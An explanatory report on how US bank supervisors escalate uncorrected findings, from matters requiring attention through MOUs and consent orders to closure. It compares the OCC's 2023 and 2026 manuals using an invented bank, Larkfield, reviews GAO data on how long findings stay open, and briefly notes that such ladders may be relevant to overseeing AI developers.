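# Escalation ladders in bank supervision, from matters requiring attention to enforcement orders, and their use for AI developers

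## The steps from a supervisory finding to an enforcement order

Bank supervisors are public officials who inspect individual banks, judge whether each one is sound and obeys the law, and press it to correct problems. Bank regulators, by contrast, write the rules for all banks, though one agency may do both jobs. Supervisors rarely start with a penalty. They usually describe a weakness in a confidential letter to the bank. If the bank doesn't correct it, they can move to a private agreement, then to a public order that a court will enforce, and in the worst cases to fines, limits on business and closure. This sequence is called an escalation ladder, and moving to a more severe step, because a weakness is serious or persists, is called escalation. Governments face a similar problem when a company that trains the most capable AI models has fallen short but has done nothing that would justify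 shutting it down. An escalation ladder is one way to respond, and bank supervision provides a long record of its successes and failures.

### Examinations and the agencies that carry them out

In a bank examination, officials may inspect any part of the bank's business. For national banks, the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 481* lets an examiner "make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Examiners read loan files, test controls and interview managers. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The agencies opened the longer cycle to more small banks in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory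 burden for community banks* (2026). At the largest banks, examiners work all year, often from offices inside the bank. They send a supervisory letter after each targeted review and a full report of examination at the end of the cycle.

Three federal agencies supervise banks, and a bank's main supervisor depends on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and also the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the remaining insured state banks and runs the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails. In March 2024, by GAO's count, the OCC supervised 941 institutions, the Federal Reserve 705 (excluding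 holding companies) and the FDIC 2,908. A large banking group commonly has two supervisors, the OCC for its national bank and the Federal Reserve for the parent company.

Examiners sum up their view of a bank in a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They rate the bank overall and on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisory responses generally become more severe as the rating worsens, and the agencies were revising the rating system in 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Prudential regulators testify before House Financial Services Committee* (2026).

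A supervisory finding is a weakness or violation that the supervisor has identified in an examination and reported to the bank in writing. Findings are routine. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the eight largest US banking groups had 121 open findings with the Federal Reserve at the end of 2025, about 15 each. The 3,316 organizations in its community banking program had 1,007, or about one for every three organizations.

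### Why supervisors start low

The case for graduated steps is that most banks will correct a weakness once an examiner points it out, and that the severe tools take a lot of work to use and can cause financial losses. Banks expect to deal with the same agency for decades and want to avoid harsher action. To impose an order on a bank that resists, the OCC must file charges, argue them at a hearing before an administrative law judge, wait for a recommended decision, issue a final one and then defend it in a federal court of appeals if the bank challenges it. Closing a bank costs its owners their investment and may cost the insurance fund money. A supervisor that used such tools for every defect would soon run out of staff and have nothing left to threaten. The OCC therefore tells examiners in its enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), to seek correction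 with "the least degree of OCC intervention that is reasonably necessary". Scholars have built a general theory, responsive regulation, on the same reasoning.

Bank supervisors follow the ladder more by custom than by legal requirement. The OCC reserves the right to take any lawful action at any time, and it skips steps when a bank may be about to fail.

### Where the powers come from

Supervisors' authority to issue findings comes from their power to examine banks. An official who may inspect everything and report on it may also, without a hearing or the bank's consent, tell the bank what needs correcting.

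Enforcement orders need separate legal authority, and for all three agencies most of it comes from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section allows an agency to act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a violation of law, or a breach of certain written conditions and agreements. The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 amended section 8 to allow cease-and-desist orders. Before then, supervisors had few options between persuasion and remedies as drastic as ending a bank's deposit insurance. Representative Wright Patman described the new powers as "flexible tools" in a passage of the congressional record quoted in the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

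Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice. In 1966, John Horne, then chair of the federal board for savings institutions, described it to Congress as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could bring abnormal risk, loss or damage if it continued. Courts have often relied on that description. The OCC and the FDIC wrote their own definition, tied to material financial harm, into a joint rule in August 2026, while the Federal Reserve applies its own test.

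### The ladder, step by step

The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe. The ranking of the last few is approximate because a fine can accompany an enforcement order, and an order can itself restrict a bank's business.

| Step | Who issues it, and under what name | Does it bind the bank? | Does the public see it? | If the bank ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | All three agencies; the FDIC formerly made "supervisory recommendations" on minor concerns | No | No | No direct consequence, though the weakness may count in the bank's rating |
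| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | All three; the FDIC's serious findings were formerly "matters requiring board attention" (MRBAs) | The bank must correct it, but no court enforces it | No | A more urgent finding at the Federal Reserve, or an enforcement action |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Federal Reserve only | As for an MRA, with a shorter deadline | No | An informal or formal enforcement action |
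| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | All three | No | Usually not | Strong evidence that a formal action is needed |
| Formal agreement | OCC; the Federal Reserve uses the name "written agreement" | Yes, though courts do not enforce it | Yes | Fines or a cease-and-desist order |
| Cease-and-desist order, or consent order if the board agrees | All three | Yes, and a federal court can enforce it | Yes | Fines, court action and, for willful breach, possible closure |
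| Civil money penalty | All three | Yes | Yes | The agency can sue to collect |
| Restriction of business | All three, by order; for banks short of capital, partly by automatic operation of law | Yes | Yes, where an order or directive imposes it | Tighter limits, fines or closure |
| Closure | The OCC for national banks, usually the state authority for state banks; the FDIC normally takes over as receiver | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |

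A supervisory observation is barely a step on the escalation ladder. Under the OCC's manual on findings, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an examiner who makes an observation must state in writing that the bank need not act on it, and may not ask for a plan or track the response. Inaction alone cannot turn an observation into a matter requiring attention (MRA); the weakness itself must meet the MRA standard. The Federal Reserve abolished observations in 2013 but has now brought them back. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an internal memo from the heads of its supervision division, presented them as a way to deal with lesser shortcomings while examiners concentrate on material financial risks. A bank that finds a serious safety-and-soundness problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable correction will presumptively receive an observation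 where it would once have received an MRA. The Federal Reserve added further guidance in September 2026 in a new *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The OCC classes lesser breaches of law as "other violations". The bank must correct them, but it need not tell the OCC when it has done so, and examiners may not track whether it has.

The matter requiring attention (MRA) is the main tool of everyday supervision. An OCC examiner must confine each MRA to a single concern and set out its cause, its likely consequence, the correction required and management's commitment, with a date and the name of the person responsible. The OCC's manual forbids phrases such as "we recommend" because they suggest that the bank has a choice. *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, a 2013 Federal Reserve policy statement, requires examiners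 to write that the board of directors "is required to" act, and the board must answer in writing. The finding stays open until the bank has made the correction and someone has validated it by checking that it is in place and works.

Although an MRA is worded as mandatory, it has little legal force of its own. Section 8 does not list ignoring a finding among the grounds for an order. Under the joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC, failure to remediate an MRA is now explicitly not an unsafe or unsound practice in itself (Orrick, 2026). An agency that wants an order must therefore show that the underlying conduct is unsafe or unlawful, just as if it had never written the finding. Banks take an MRA seriously because of what they expect may follow, including a worse rating.

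**The urgent finding.** Only the Federal Reserve splits its binding findings by urgency. It issues an MRIA for matters that could pose significant risk to the bank's safety, significant breaches of law, possible significant harm to consumers, and repeat criticisms that have grown more important because the bank neglected them. An examiner can therefore raise a neglected MRA to an MRIA before anyone considers an enforcement action. The OCC has no such intermediate step. When GAO compared the agencies in 2024, OCC examiners used the MRA label both for minor concerns and for those that demanded the board's immediate attention, whereas the FDIC reserved its MRBA for the latter.

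**Informal enforcement actions.** An MOU looks much like an order. The OCC drafts it, the bank's board signs it, and it lists corrections with deadlines. But it is not legally binding, and the OCC does not count it as a "written agreement" whose breach would support action under section 8. It is useful partly as evidence, because a board that has signed a list of corrections and failed to make them will find it hard to argue that a formal action is premature. The OCC generally uses an MOU when a bank has left a financially important MRA uncorrected for too long.

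Two other informal actions have more serious consequences. The OCC can set an individual minimum capital ratio, telling a bank to hold more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) than the general rules require. A bank that falls short risks a public capital directive. The OCC can also issue a notice of deficiency, telling a bank that it has failed a written safety standard and must submit a plan, generally within 30 days. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or does not carry it out, the OCC must order it to correct the deficiency. The OCC does not have to prove an unsafe or unsound practice to take this route, so it can act on serious weaknesses in information technology or internal controls that are unlikely to cause material financial harm.

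A formal agreement is the mildest of the main public enforcement actions. A bank that breaches it can be fined, but the OCC cannot ask a court to enforce it. A cease-and-desist order is stronger. It can forbid conduct, and it can also require a bank to repay customers, hire qualified managers, sell assets or stop growing. The OCC can ask a federal district court to enforce the order, and a willful violation is grounds for placing the bank in receivership, the legal process in which the FDIC takes over a failed bank and winds it up.

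A consent order has the same legal effect as a cease-and-desist order, but the bank agrees to it without a hearing. The agency sends the bank's board a draft, and the board signs it. If the board refuses, the OCC prepares formal charges. When a practice threatens to make a bank insolvent or to harm depositors before that process can finish, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once. The bank then has 10 days to challenge it in court.

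An agency can impose civil money penalties on a bank or on the individuals who run it. Section 8 allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for recklessly engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice that is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the offender a gain. The maximum is higher for those who knowingly engage in such a practice and cause a substantial loss or make a substantial gain. An agency can also fine a bank for violating a formal order, including by missing a deadline the order sets.

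**Limits on business, and closure.** An agency can choose to restrict a bank's growth or activities through a cease-and-desist order. A separate system, prompt corrective action, requires some measures when a bank's capital falls too low. It sorts insured banks into five categories by their capital. An "undercapitalized" bank faces limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business once it has notice of its category. A bank one category lower also faces limits on executives' pay, and the agency must take at least one further measure, such as requiring new capital or replacing directors. A "critically undercapitalized" bank must normally go into receivership or conservatorship (in which an official runs the bank in place of its management) within 90 days, though the agencies can agree on an extension or a different remedy. The OCC can also close a bank on other grounds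 while it still has capital.

These automatic triggers all depend on capital. A bank with poor controls and ample capital sets off none of them, so whether it moves up the ladder depends on the supervisor's willingness to act.

### Why findings stay secret

Federal law generally requires agencies to publish final orders, while findings, ratings and most informal actions stay confidential. A bank may not even reveal that it is subject to a memorandum of understanding unless the OCC's disclosure rules allow it. OCC (2026), which proposes loosening those rules, describes them as generally requiring a bank to get the agency's approval before it discloses supervisory information. The current text of the rules also suggests that unauthorized disclosure may be a crime.

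The main argument for secrecy is that a rumor of weakness can make a bank collapse, even when the bank could have repaired the weakness, because the bank has lent out most of the money that its depositors can withdraw on demand. The OCC also argues that examiners would soften their criticism if it might start a run, and that bankers would volunteer less. A banker's recollection in Banking Exchange, *Oil patch bank exam 300 miles down the hall*, shows how seriously banks have taken the danger of a run. After Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma collapsed in 1982, the OCC wanted to examine the narrator's bank almost immediately. The chief executive feared that news of an examination would raise doubts about the bank's soundness, so the examiners worked out of sight, in borrowed rooms at another bank in Dallas.

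The same story illustrates the case against secrecy. The bank was about to sell shares, and the chief executive worried that local people would not buy them. They had the most reason to want to know what the examiners were looking for. Shareholders who knew of a long-neglected finding could sell their stock or demand that management fix the problem, and large depositors could ask for better terms or leave. While the finding is secret, the supervisor has to apply all of that pressure itself.

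Secrecy also makes the supervisor harder to hold accountable. The OCC now admits that its rules give too little weight to the transparency that accountability requires. Outsiders could not read its instructions for writing findings until August 27, 2026, when it first published its manual on MRAs (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-41*, 2026).

The fear of runs is a good reason for keeping a finding about liquidity or capital confidential, but a much weaker one for a stale finding about record-keeping. The OCC criticizes its current rules as "one-size-fits-all" and has proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, such as merger negotiations or the hiring of a senior executive, under safeguards such as confidentiality agreements. Those exceptions serve banks' business needs, and ordinary depositors and shareholders would still usually first learn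 of a weakness when the agency published a formal action.

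## How the US national bank regulator escalates an uncorrected finding

Larkfield National Bank is an invented regional bank, large enough for OCC examiners to work there all year. Like other banks, it keeps a contingency funding plan, which sets out how it would raise cash if depositors withdrew money faster than expected. The plan assumes that Larkfield can borrow several billion dollars within a day by pledging its bonds as security. The bank's one weakness is that its staff have never tested this assumption by moving bonds to a lender or drawing a trial loan, so they do not know whether the money would arrive in a day or in a week.

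The OCC's two manuals of August 27, 2026, one on findings and one on enforcement actions, explain how examiners should handle such a weakness. The dates below are invented but fit the time limits in the manuals. Most of those limits are internal policy, and a bank cannot go to court over a limit the OCC has missed.

### Writing the finding

Examiners begin a review of Larkfield's liquidity on January 11, 2027, and the bank receives their supervisory letter on March 1. It contains one MRA, which concerns an untested plan. Such a plan can fall within the OCC's current focus on material financial risk even if it does no harm on an ordinary day. The OCC and the FDIC used a very similar case as an illustration in their joint rule (Federal Register, 2026). They explained that a bank without proper arrangements for emergency funding may suffer no harm now, but may run short of cash under stress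 and so expose the Deposit Insurance Fund to a loss.

The OCC requires examiners to write every MRA under five headings, known as the Five Cs. Larkfield's might run like this:

- Concern: the bank has never tested whether it can borrow as its plan assumes. The examiners must explain why this falls short of prudent practice and what harm could follow. If they also dislike the bank's deposit forecasts, that needs a separate MRA.
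- Cause: the treasury department wrote the plan, and nobody had the job of testing it. Examiners name the people responsible whenever possible. If they cannot see the cause, they direct management to find it as part of the correction.
- Consequence: in a run, the bank might be unable to pay its depositors and could fail. Examiners may warn of further action where appropriate, but they should consult the OCC's lawyers before they mention an enforcement action.
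- Corrective action: the board and management must test every major source of emergency cash and repair whatever does not work. The examiners set the minimum result, in terms they can measure, and leave the method to the bank.
- Commitment: the chief financial officer undertakes to finish the work by September 30, 2027.

Managers often cannot settle the last two items before the examiners leave. In that case, the examiners must obtain a commitment and the bank must tell the OCC what it will do, both within 30 days of the bank receiving the letter. Larkfield's deadline is March 31. A small bank with simple operations may not need a formal plan.

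The 30 days apply only to the bank's commitment to fix the problem. The manual sets no standard period for the correction itself and instructs examiners to balance the urgency of the problem against the benefits of a careful solution. How long an MRA stays open therefore depends mostly on the date in the commitment. If a supervisor accepts a distant date, every later step of escalation is delayed too.

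### Checking the correction

Examiners must assess and record progress every quarter until they can validate the correction, unless the examiner in charge or a more senior official approves a different schedule. At the June 2027 check, Larkfield has signed agreements with two lenders but tested neither. It could ask for more time, but only in writing and before the deadline. An official who grants an extension must record the reasons, including the risk of waiting.

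On September 20, Larkfield reports that it has finished. The examiners mark the MRA "pending validation", which means that the bank has taken its corrective action but validation is still incomplete.

Validation starts with the bank's internal audit department, which checks the work of other departments. If the OCC rates internal audit satisfactory and the auditors have already validated a correction, examiners must rely substantially on their work. Larkfield's auditors have a satisfactory rating but have not looked at the funding plan, and the examiners may not make the bank add it to an audit just so the OCC can use the result. The examiners do the work themselves, in a review that begins on November 1, 2027. They find that the correction does not work. Larkfield drew one small loan from the first lender, and the second rejected a third of the bonds Larkfield offered.

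The MRA is now "past due". Examiners use that status when a bank has missed its deadline or, as here, when they find during validation that the correction is ineffective. If the plan had worked, they would have had to mark the MRA "closed". They can also close an MRA when circumstances have changed and the concern no longer applies, for instance because the bank has sold the business involved.

Larkfield could stay at this point for a long time. The manuals set no limit on how many months can pass or deadlines can be missed before a past-due MRA must become an enforcement action. Under the OCC's enforcement manual, escalation may be unnecessary when managers have a record of correcting problems or have already begun a reasonable and prompt correction. A bank that can show some progress each quarter can therefore argue for more time.

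Congress has removed part of this discretion for some weaknesses, though not for an untested funding plan. If a bank does not correct a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, after the OCC has reported it to the bank, the OCC may be legally required to issue a cease-and-desist order.

### From a private agreement to a public order

The OCC aims to propose an enforcement action within 180 days of the start of the review that led it to decide the bank needed one. Larkfield's review began on November 1, 2027, so the target date is April 29, 2028. The nearly ten months between the start of the original examination and this review do not count.

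The OCC decides on February 1, 2028, to seek an MOU. It then has 30 days to send the board a draft and another 30 to obtain signatures. The board signs on March 31. The examiners change the MRA's status to "escalated", which they may do only when satisfied that the MOU covers the original concern.

An MOU suits Larkfield because the examiners think the weakness could cause serious harm but do not yet think that harm is likely. If they thought it likely, the bank would be engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, and the manual advises against an MOU in that case. The OCC also escalates faster against large or complex banks, and it may go straight to a formal action at a big bank over a problem that would lead to an MOU at a small one.

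Larkfield's MOU does not call for an action plan, so the examiners must make their first check within 120 days of signature, by July 29, 2028. They start on July 10. The bank has run more tests, but it can still raise only half the cash it was counting on. It has also taken in a large volume of deposits above the insurance limit, and those depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The OCC concludes that a costly failure has become likely if nothing changes, and that the weakness is now an unsafe or unsound practice. Without the new deposits, the OCC might have had no ground for a cease-and-desist order, however long Larkfield had left the MRA uncorrected.

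A second 180-day period began on July 10 and runs until January 6, 2029. The OCC sends the board a proposed consent order on October 16, 2028, and the board signs on November 15, the last of the 30 days allowed. Larkfield may not reveal the draft, but the order becomes public when both sides have signed, and the OCC lists it in its next monthly announcement. By the time depositors can read about the weakness, the board has known of it for more than 20 months, even though the OCC has met all its deadlines.

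Each section of the order, called an article, sets requirements and deadlines. The order may contain only what is needed to correct the weakness. It requires an action plan, which Larkfield submits on December 15. The OCC should generally answer within 30 days, and on January 12, 2029, it replies that it has "no supervisory objection", meaning that the bank may go ahead. Examiners must first check compliance within 90 days of that reply, by April 12, and must return at least once in every supervisory cycle. At each visit they mark every article "in compliance" or "not in compliance", with no category for good progress. An article marked "in compliance" can be marked "not in compliance" at a later visit.

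If Larkfield fails the April check, the OCC will consider fining the bank, taking action against directors or managers, or imposing a harsher order. It can also ask a federal district court to enforce the existing order, a decision made case by case under the manual. An order gives the OCC stronger powers than an MOU does, but officials still have to decide to use them.

Larkfield instead passes a full test in the fall of 2029, so the OCC can terminate the order for "substantial compliance", which means the bank has met the essential requirements, even if minor, isolated ones remain. For example, a bank that has proved it can raise the cash would not stay under a public order just because it hadn't finished updating a staff handbook. The OCC can also end or soften an order that has become outdated or unnecessary.

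### The route through 12 CFR 30

The notice of deficiency requires no proof of an unsafe or unsound practice. It is based on a separate law and on the standards in part 30 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (12 CFR 30). This route would be useful if Larkfield had never taken the risky deposits and the OCC's lawyers doubted in July 2028 that they could justify a cease-and-desist order. The examiners might then treat the untested plan as one sign of a serious risk management failure, which the manual lists as a possible reason to use part 30 against a large or complex bank.

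If the OCC decided on August 1, 2028, to use this route, the steps would be:

1. The OCC sends Larkfield a confidential notice of deficiency within 30 days, by August 31.
2. Larkfield submits a safety and soundness plan within 30 days, by September 30, stating what it will do and when.
3. The OCC approves the plan or asks for more information within another 30 days, by October 30.
4. If Larkfield has sent no acceptable plan, the OCC gives notice that it intends to issue an order. Assuming it decides this on October 30, the notice is due by November 29.
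5. Larkfield has 14 days to object, until December 13.
6. The OCC decides within 30 days, by January 12, 2029, and publishes any order it issues.

The sequence takes 164 days if each side uses all its time, but the OCC can shorten it or make an order effective immediately. A consent order would be quicker if the board cooperates, but part 30 has a clear advantage if the board is hostile. Under part 30, the bank can object in writing but does not get the hearing before an administrative law judge that a contested cease-and-desist order requires.

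The resulting safety and soundness order has nearly the same force, and a district court can enforce it. The main difference is that willfully violating it is not in itself a ground for receivership. The law also requires the OCC to take additional measures if a bank with an uncorrected deficiency has opened or changed hands in the past two years, or has grown extraordinarily fast in the past 18 months.

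The 2026 manual suggests a notice of deficiency for serious weaknesses in a large bank's controls or risk management that may not meet even the standard for an MRA. This leaves an odd gap, because examiners could respond to a weakness below that standard with a non-binding observation or with a process that can end in a public order, but not with an ordinary finding. The manual also tells examiners to prefer the ordinary supervisory process where appropriate, which may discourage them from using a notice of deficiency in the cases where it is most useful. The OCC does not treat failure to meet the part 30 standards as a violation of law, so that failure alone supports neither an MRA nor an order under section 8.

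### What the OCC removed from the 2023 manual

Larkfield would have faced a steeper ladder under the enforcement manual that the OCC issued in May 2023. The main differences are these:

| Point | May 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has failed to correct MRAs | Presumption of formal action | No presumption; generally an MOU if the MRA concerns material financial risk |
| Overall CAMELS rating of 3 | Presumption of formal action | No presumption |
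| Weaknesses that persist | Appendix C: limits on growth, then a smaller bank | Appendix C deleted |
| Target for proposing an action | 180 days from the start of the review | The same |
| First check on an action | Within 180 days of signature | Within 90 days of the OCC's acceptance of the bank's plan, or 120 days of signature if no plan is required |
| When a correction counts as complete | When it works and can last | When it works |
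| When an action ends | When the bank complies with every article, with exceptions for outdated articles and those moved to a new action | On substantial compliance |

Under the 2023 manual, officials presumed that a bank that had not corrected its MRAs should face a formal action, whatever its rating or financial condition, and they needed a reason to choose something milder. The OCC still weighed all the circumstances, and examiners were supposed to consider an informal action when a sound bank had been slow to correct a weakness. Under the 2026 manual, officials start from the principle that a bank should have a chance to correct the problem before each more severe step.

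The presumption would have applied to Larkfield by November 2027, when the examiners found that the bank's correction had failed. The document the board signed on March 31, 2028, could then have been public. A cease-and-desist order would still have needed a legal ground, but a formal agreement, which is also public, could have satisfied the presumption. Depositors would have learned of the weakness seven and a half months earlier, before the bank took in the additional uninsured money.

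The 2023 manual also gave more weight to a broken MOU. Its model letter warned a board that failure to comply with an MOU "may be an unsafe or unsound banking practice", a possible ground for an order. The 2026 manual has no model letter and no such warning.

A low rating could once trigger escalation too. If examiners had lowered Larkfield's overall rating to 3, the OCC would have presumed that a formal action was appropriate. The presumption was especially strong if the bank was deteriorating, its management was also rated 3 or worse, or the OCC doubted that the board could correct the problems in time. For banks rated 4 or 5, the OCC favored a cease-and-desist order, a consent order or a directive under prompt corrective action. The new manual still uses ratings to decide when a bank may need extra capital, but a low rating no longer creates a presumption in favor of an order.

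Appendix C dealt with banks that had stayed in trouble for years. OCC (2023), the bulletin that introduced it, explained that it generally applied to banks under "heightened standards", the stricter part 30 guidelines for large banks, though the manual allowed the OCC to apply it to any bank. A bank could qualify as having "persistent weaknesses" in several ways:

- an overall or management rating of 3 or worse for more than three years, or at least three poor assessments of its risk management over the same period;
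- failure to carry out everything required by a formal action in a timely manner;
- several enforcement actions signed or outstanding within three years.

The OCC then presumed that it should take further and "increasingly severe" action. It could limit the bank's growth, business activities or dividends, or require it to hold more capital or cash. If that failed, it would consider requiring the bank to shed assets, sell businesses or leave some of its markets.

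Larkfield could have met this definition on the day it signed the consent order, because the MOU and the order both fell within three years. Its directors would have known that the OCC might cap the bank's growth if it failed another check, and might later tell them to sell part of the bank. Under the 2026 manual, they know only that the OCC will consider further measures.

OCC (2026), the bulletin accompanying the new manuals, lists the deletion of Appendix C as a significant change but gives no specific reason for it and does not mention the lost presumptions. The OCC has kept its legal powers, including the power to restrict a bank's growth by order, but it has dropped the presumption and the public warning. These mattered because restrictions on a large bank are costly and certain to meet resistance. A written policy made it easier for officials to impose restrictions and harder for a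 bank to argue that the OCC had singled it out.

The case for removing the presumptions is that they could push examiners toward formal action over weaknesses that posed little danger to a bank. An uncorrected MRA about paperwork triggered the same presumption as one about liquidity. But the OCC has separately narrowed the grounds for issuing an MRA, so nearly all findings that still qualify should be serious. A presumption of formal action would make more sense for these findings than it did for the broader set in 2023.

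The change in the timing of the first check is harder to judge. In Larkfield's case, the new deadline is April 12, 2029, about a month earlier than the old deadline of May 14. But when an order requires a plan, the 90 days start only once the OCC has accepted it. If the OCC accepts the plan more than three months after the order is signed, the check can come later than the old rule allowed.

### Closing a finding without waiting to see if it lasts

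Under the 2023 manual, examiners checking compliance with an enforcement action first verified that the bank had done what it promised, then validated that the correction was effective and sustainable. If too little time had passed to judge whether the correction would last, the relevant article of the action remained "not in compliance". The 2026 manuals drop the second step, and under them examiners "must not delay closing an MRA to assess the sustainability of the corrective action".

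The Federal Reserve has adopted much the same policy. In October 2025 it instructed examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit for validation when it had a satisfactory rating. Guynn and Williams revised this in April 2026. Examiners must now assess the auditors' validation before relying on it. They validate the correction themselves if the bank has no internal audit, or if its auditors are ineffective or have not validated the correction. They may not test over time whether a correction lasts, or delay ending an enforcement action to review unrelated matters. If a correction later fails, they are to issue a new MRA or MRIA, or take more forceful action.

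The agencies' reasons are delay and duplicated work. In the Federal Register, the OCC and the FDIC acknowledged that they had often kept MRAs open long after banks had fully corrected the problem, because examiners wanted to see whether the correction would last. This inflated the number of open findings and could distract boards and examiners from current problems. Repeating tests that competent auditors have already done also takes up examiners' time.

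According to Orrick, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former vice chair for supervision, raised concerns in a speech on November 18, 2025 about proposals to let banks' internal audit functions determine whether a finding has been remedied. The difficulty is that the auditors work for the bank that wants the finding closed. The rules provide some protection because supervisors rate the audit function, and OCC examiners with a specific concern may ask for limited further information. But a satisfactory rating covers the whole audit department and may hide poor work on a technical subject such as emergency funding.

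A correction can also lapse after an honest and competent audit has confirmed it. Suppose Larkfield's test in September 2027 had succeeded and its auditors had confirmed the result. The OCC would have closed the MRA that fall. If the treasurer then left in 2028, the tests stopped, and one of the lenders changed which kinds of bonds it accepts, the plan would be as unreliable as it was at the start by the time examiners looked at it again in 2029.

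They would then issue a "repeat" MRA. The OCC's manual uses this label when a bank has corrected a finding and the OCC has closed it, but a substantially similar one recurs within three years of the closure. Larkfield would again have 30 days to make a commitment, and it would face a new deadline and quarterly checks. The label does not automatically move the bank to a higher step, but the law firm Crowell, in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), reads it as an invitation to escalate and advises banks to keep testing whether their corrections last.

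Whether the new rule is sensible depends on the kind of correction. When a bank has repaid customers it overcharged, the work is finished, and keeping the finding open for another year achieves little. But a funding plan has to work on some unknown future day, with different staff and lenders, and one successful test is weak evidence that it will. The manuals apply the same rule to both. Examiners can test the plan again in an ordinary examination after closing the MRA, but the manual on findings does not require it.

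Later checks also require staff. Barr noted in the same speech that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026 (RegReport, *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision*, 2025). He argued that the cuts would impair supervisors' ability to act with the necessary speed and force. Relying on internal audit frees some of examiners' time, but after cuts of that size a supervisor may have little time to revisit findings it has already closed.

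## How long findings stay open and whether escalation works

Neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve sets a standard period for correcting a finding. GAO published a detailed analysis of their records in November 2024, which covers all 6,775 findings that the OCC issued from January 2018 through May 2023. Findings generally closed within 12 to 18 months. An estimated 72% closed within two years, about 12% between two and three years, and about 4% between three and four. The remaining 12% stayed open for more than four years.

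These figures predate the rule changes of 2025 and 2026, so they include time examiners spent waiting to see whether a completed correction would last.

### Estimating durations from unfinished cases

Many findings were still open when the data ended on May 31, 2023, so the time they would take to close was unknown. Leaving them out would have understated how long banks take to close findings, because slow cases are the most likely to still be open. GAO therefore used the life-table method, which demographers developed to estimate lifespans when many people in the data are still alive.

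The analyst divides the time since each finding was issued into intervals, then calculates what share of the findings open at the start of each interval closed during it. The table applies this method to 100 invented findings.

| Year after issue | Open at start | Closed during the year | Still open when the data end | Effective number | Share closing | Estimated share still open at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
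| First | 100 | 45 | 20 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 35 | 12 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 30% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 50% | 15% |

Of 100 findings, 45 close in their first year. Another 20 are still open but less than a year old when the data end. Because the analyst has watched these for only part of the year, the usual convention is to count each as half a finding. The first-year closure rate is then 45 out of an effective 90, or 50%. In the second year, 12 of an effective 30 close, or 40%. The share still open after two years is therefore 50% times 60%, or 30%, so an estimated 70% close within two years.

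Of the 100 findings, 57 closed within two years, but 57% is too low an estimate of the two-year closure rate because it counts recent findings that are still open as slow. Dividing by only the 62 findings that have closed gives 92%, which is too high because it leaves out those still open.

The method assumes that recent findings will close at the same pace as earlier ones at the same age. If examiners or banks sped up or slowed down during the period, the estimate will be inaccurate. The estimate is also weakest for the longest durations. In the example, only two findings remain under observation after three years. GAO had far more data, but no finding issued after May 2019 was old enough to be followed for four full years, so its four-year estimate depends heavily on findings from the first year and a half of the period.

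### The findings that stay open longest

GAO also reported that about 9% of the findings the OCC issued in 2018 were still open in May 2023. This figure is not directly comparable to the 12%, which is an estimate of the share of all findings issued over the whole period that will last more than four years. The 9% covers only one year's findings and counts those still open on one date, when the 2018 findings were between almost four and a half and nearly five and a half years old. It therefore excludes a finding from January 2018 that closed in March 2022, even though that finding lasted more than four years.

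Findings issued in most of the period's 65 months were too recent to have been open for four years, so the 12% does not mean that more than 800 of the 6,775 findings had been open that long.

The old findings from 2018 belonged to 26 institutions, a small fraction of those the OCC supervises. About half of the findings were linked to enforcement actions, and those weaknesses had lasted more than four years even though the OCC had escalated them. The rest had stayed open just as long with no linked enforcement action. Some of those banks may have been making steady progress on a hard problem, but the figures would look the same if the OCC had not followed up.

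Findings open for more than four years mostly concerned commercial credit (lending to businesses, including on commercial property), enterprise governance and operations, and information technology. OCC examiners told GAO that technology and enterprise-wide problems take longer to resolve because they are complex and need more resources. That is plausible, since replacing a core computer system can take years. But these three subjects were also the most common among all OCC findings, so they would account for many of the old findings even if they closed at an average pace. GAO's text does not give closure rates by subject.

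GAO made similar estimates for the other two agencies. Each figure in the table's last column is 100% minus the others, so it is approximate.

| Findings | Number | Closed within 2 years | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 4 years | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 6,775 | 72% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Federal Reserve | 6,866 | 72% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| FDIC, larger or more complex banks | 3,793 | 80% | 14% | 2% | 4% |
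| FDIC, other banks, serious findings from July 2020 | 1,553 | 89% | 6% | Not measured | Not measured |

The figures in this table are not comparable enough to rank the agencies. The FDIC's figures for larger banks include its minor recommendations, which should be quicker to fix, while the Federal Reserve might not put minor concerns in writing. The FDIC's other row covers generally smaller and simpler banks over less than three years. The OCC's and Federal Reserve's figures are more comparable. They are identical at two years, but the share of findings lasting beyond four years is more than twice as large at the OCC, for reasons that can't be determined from these estimates alone.

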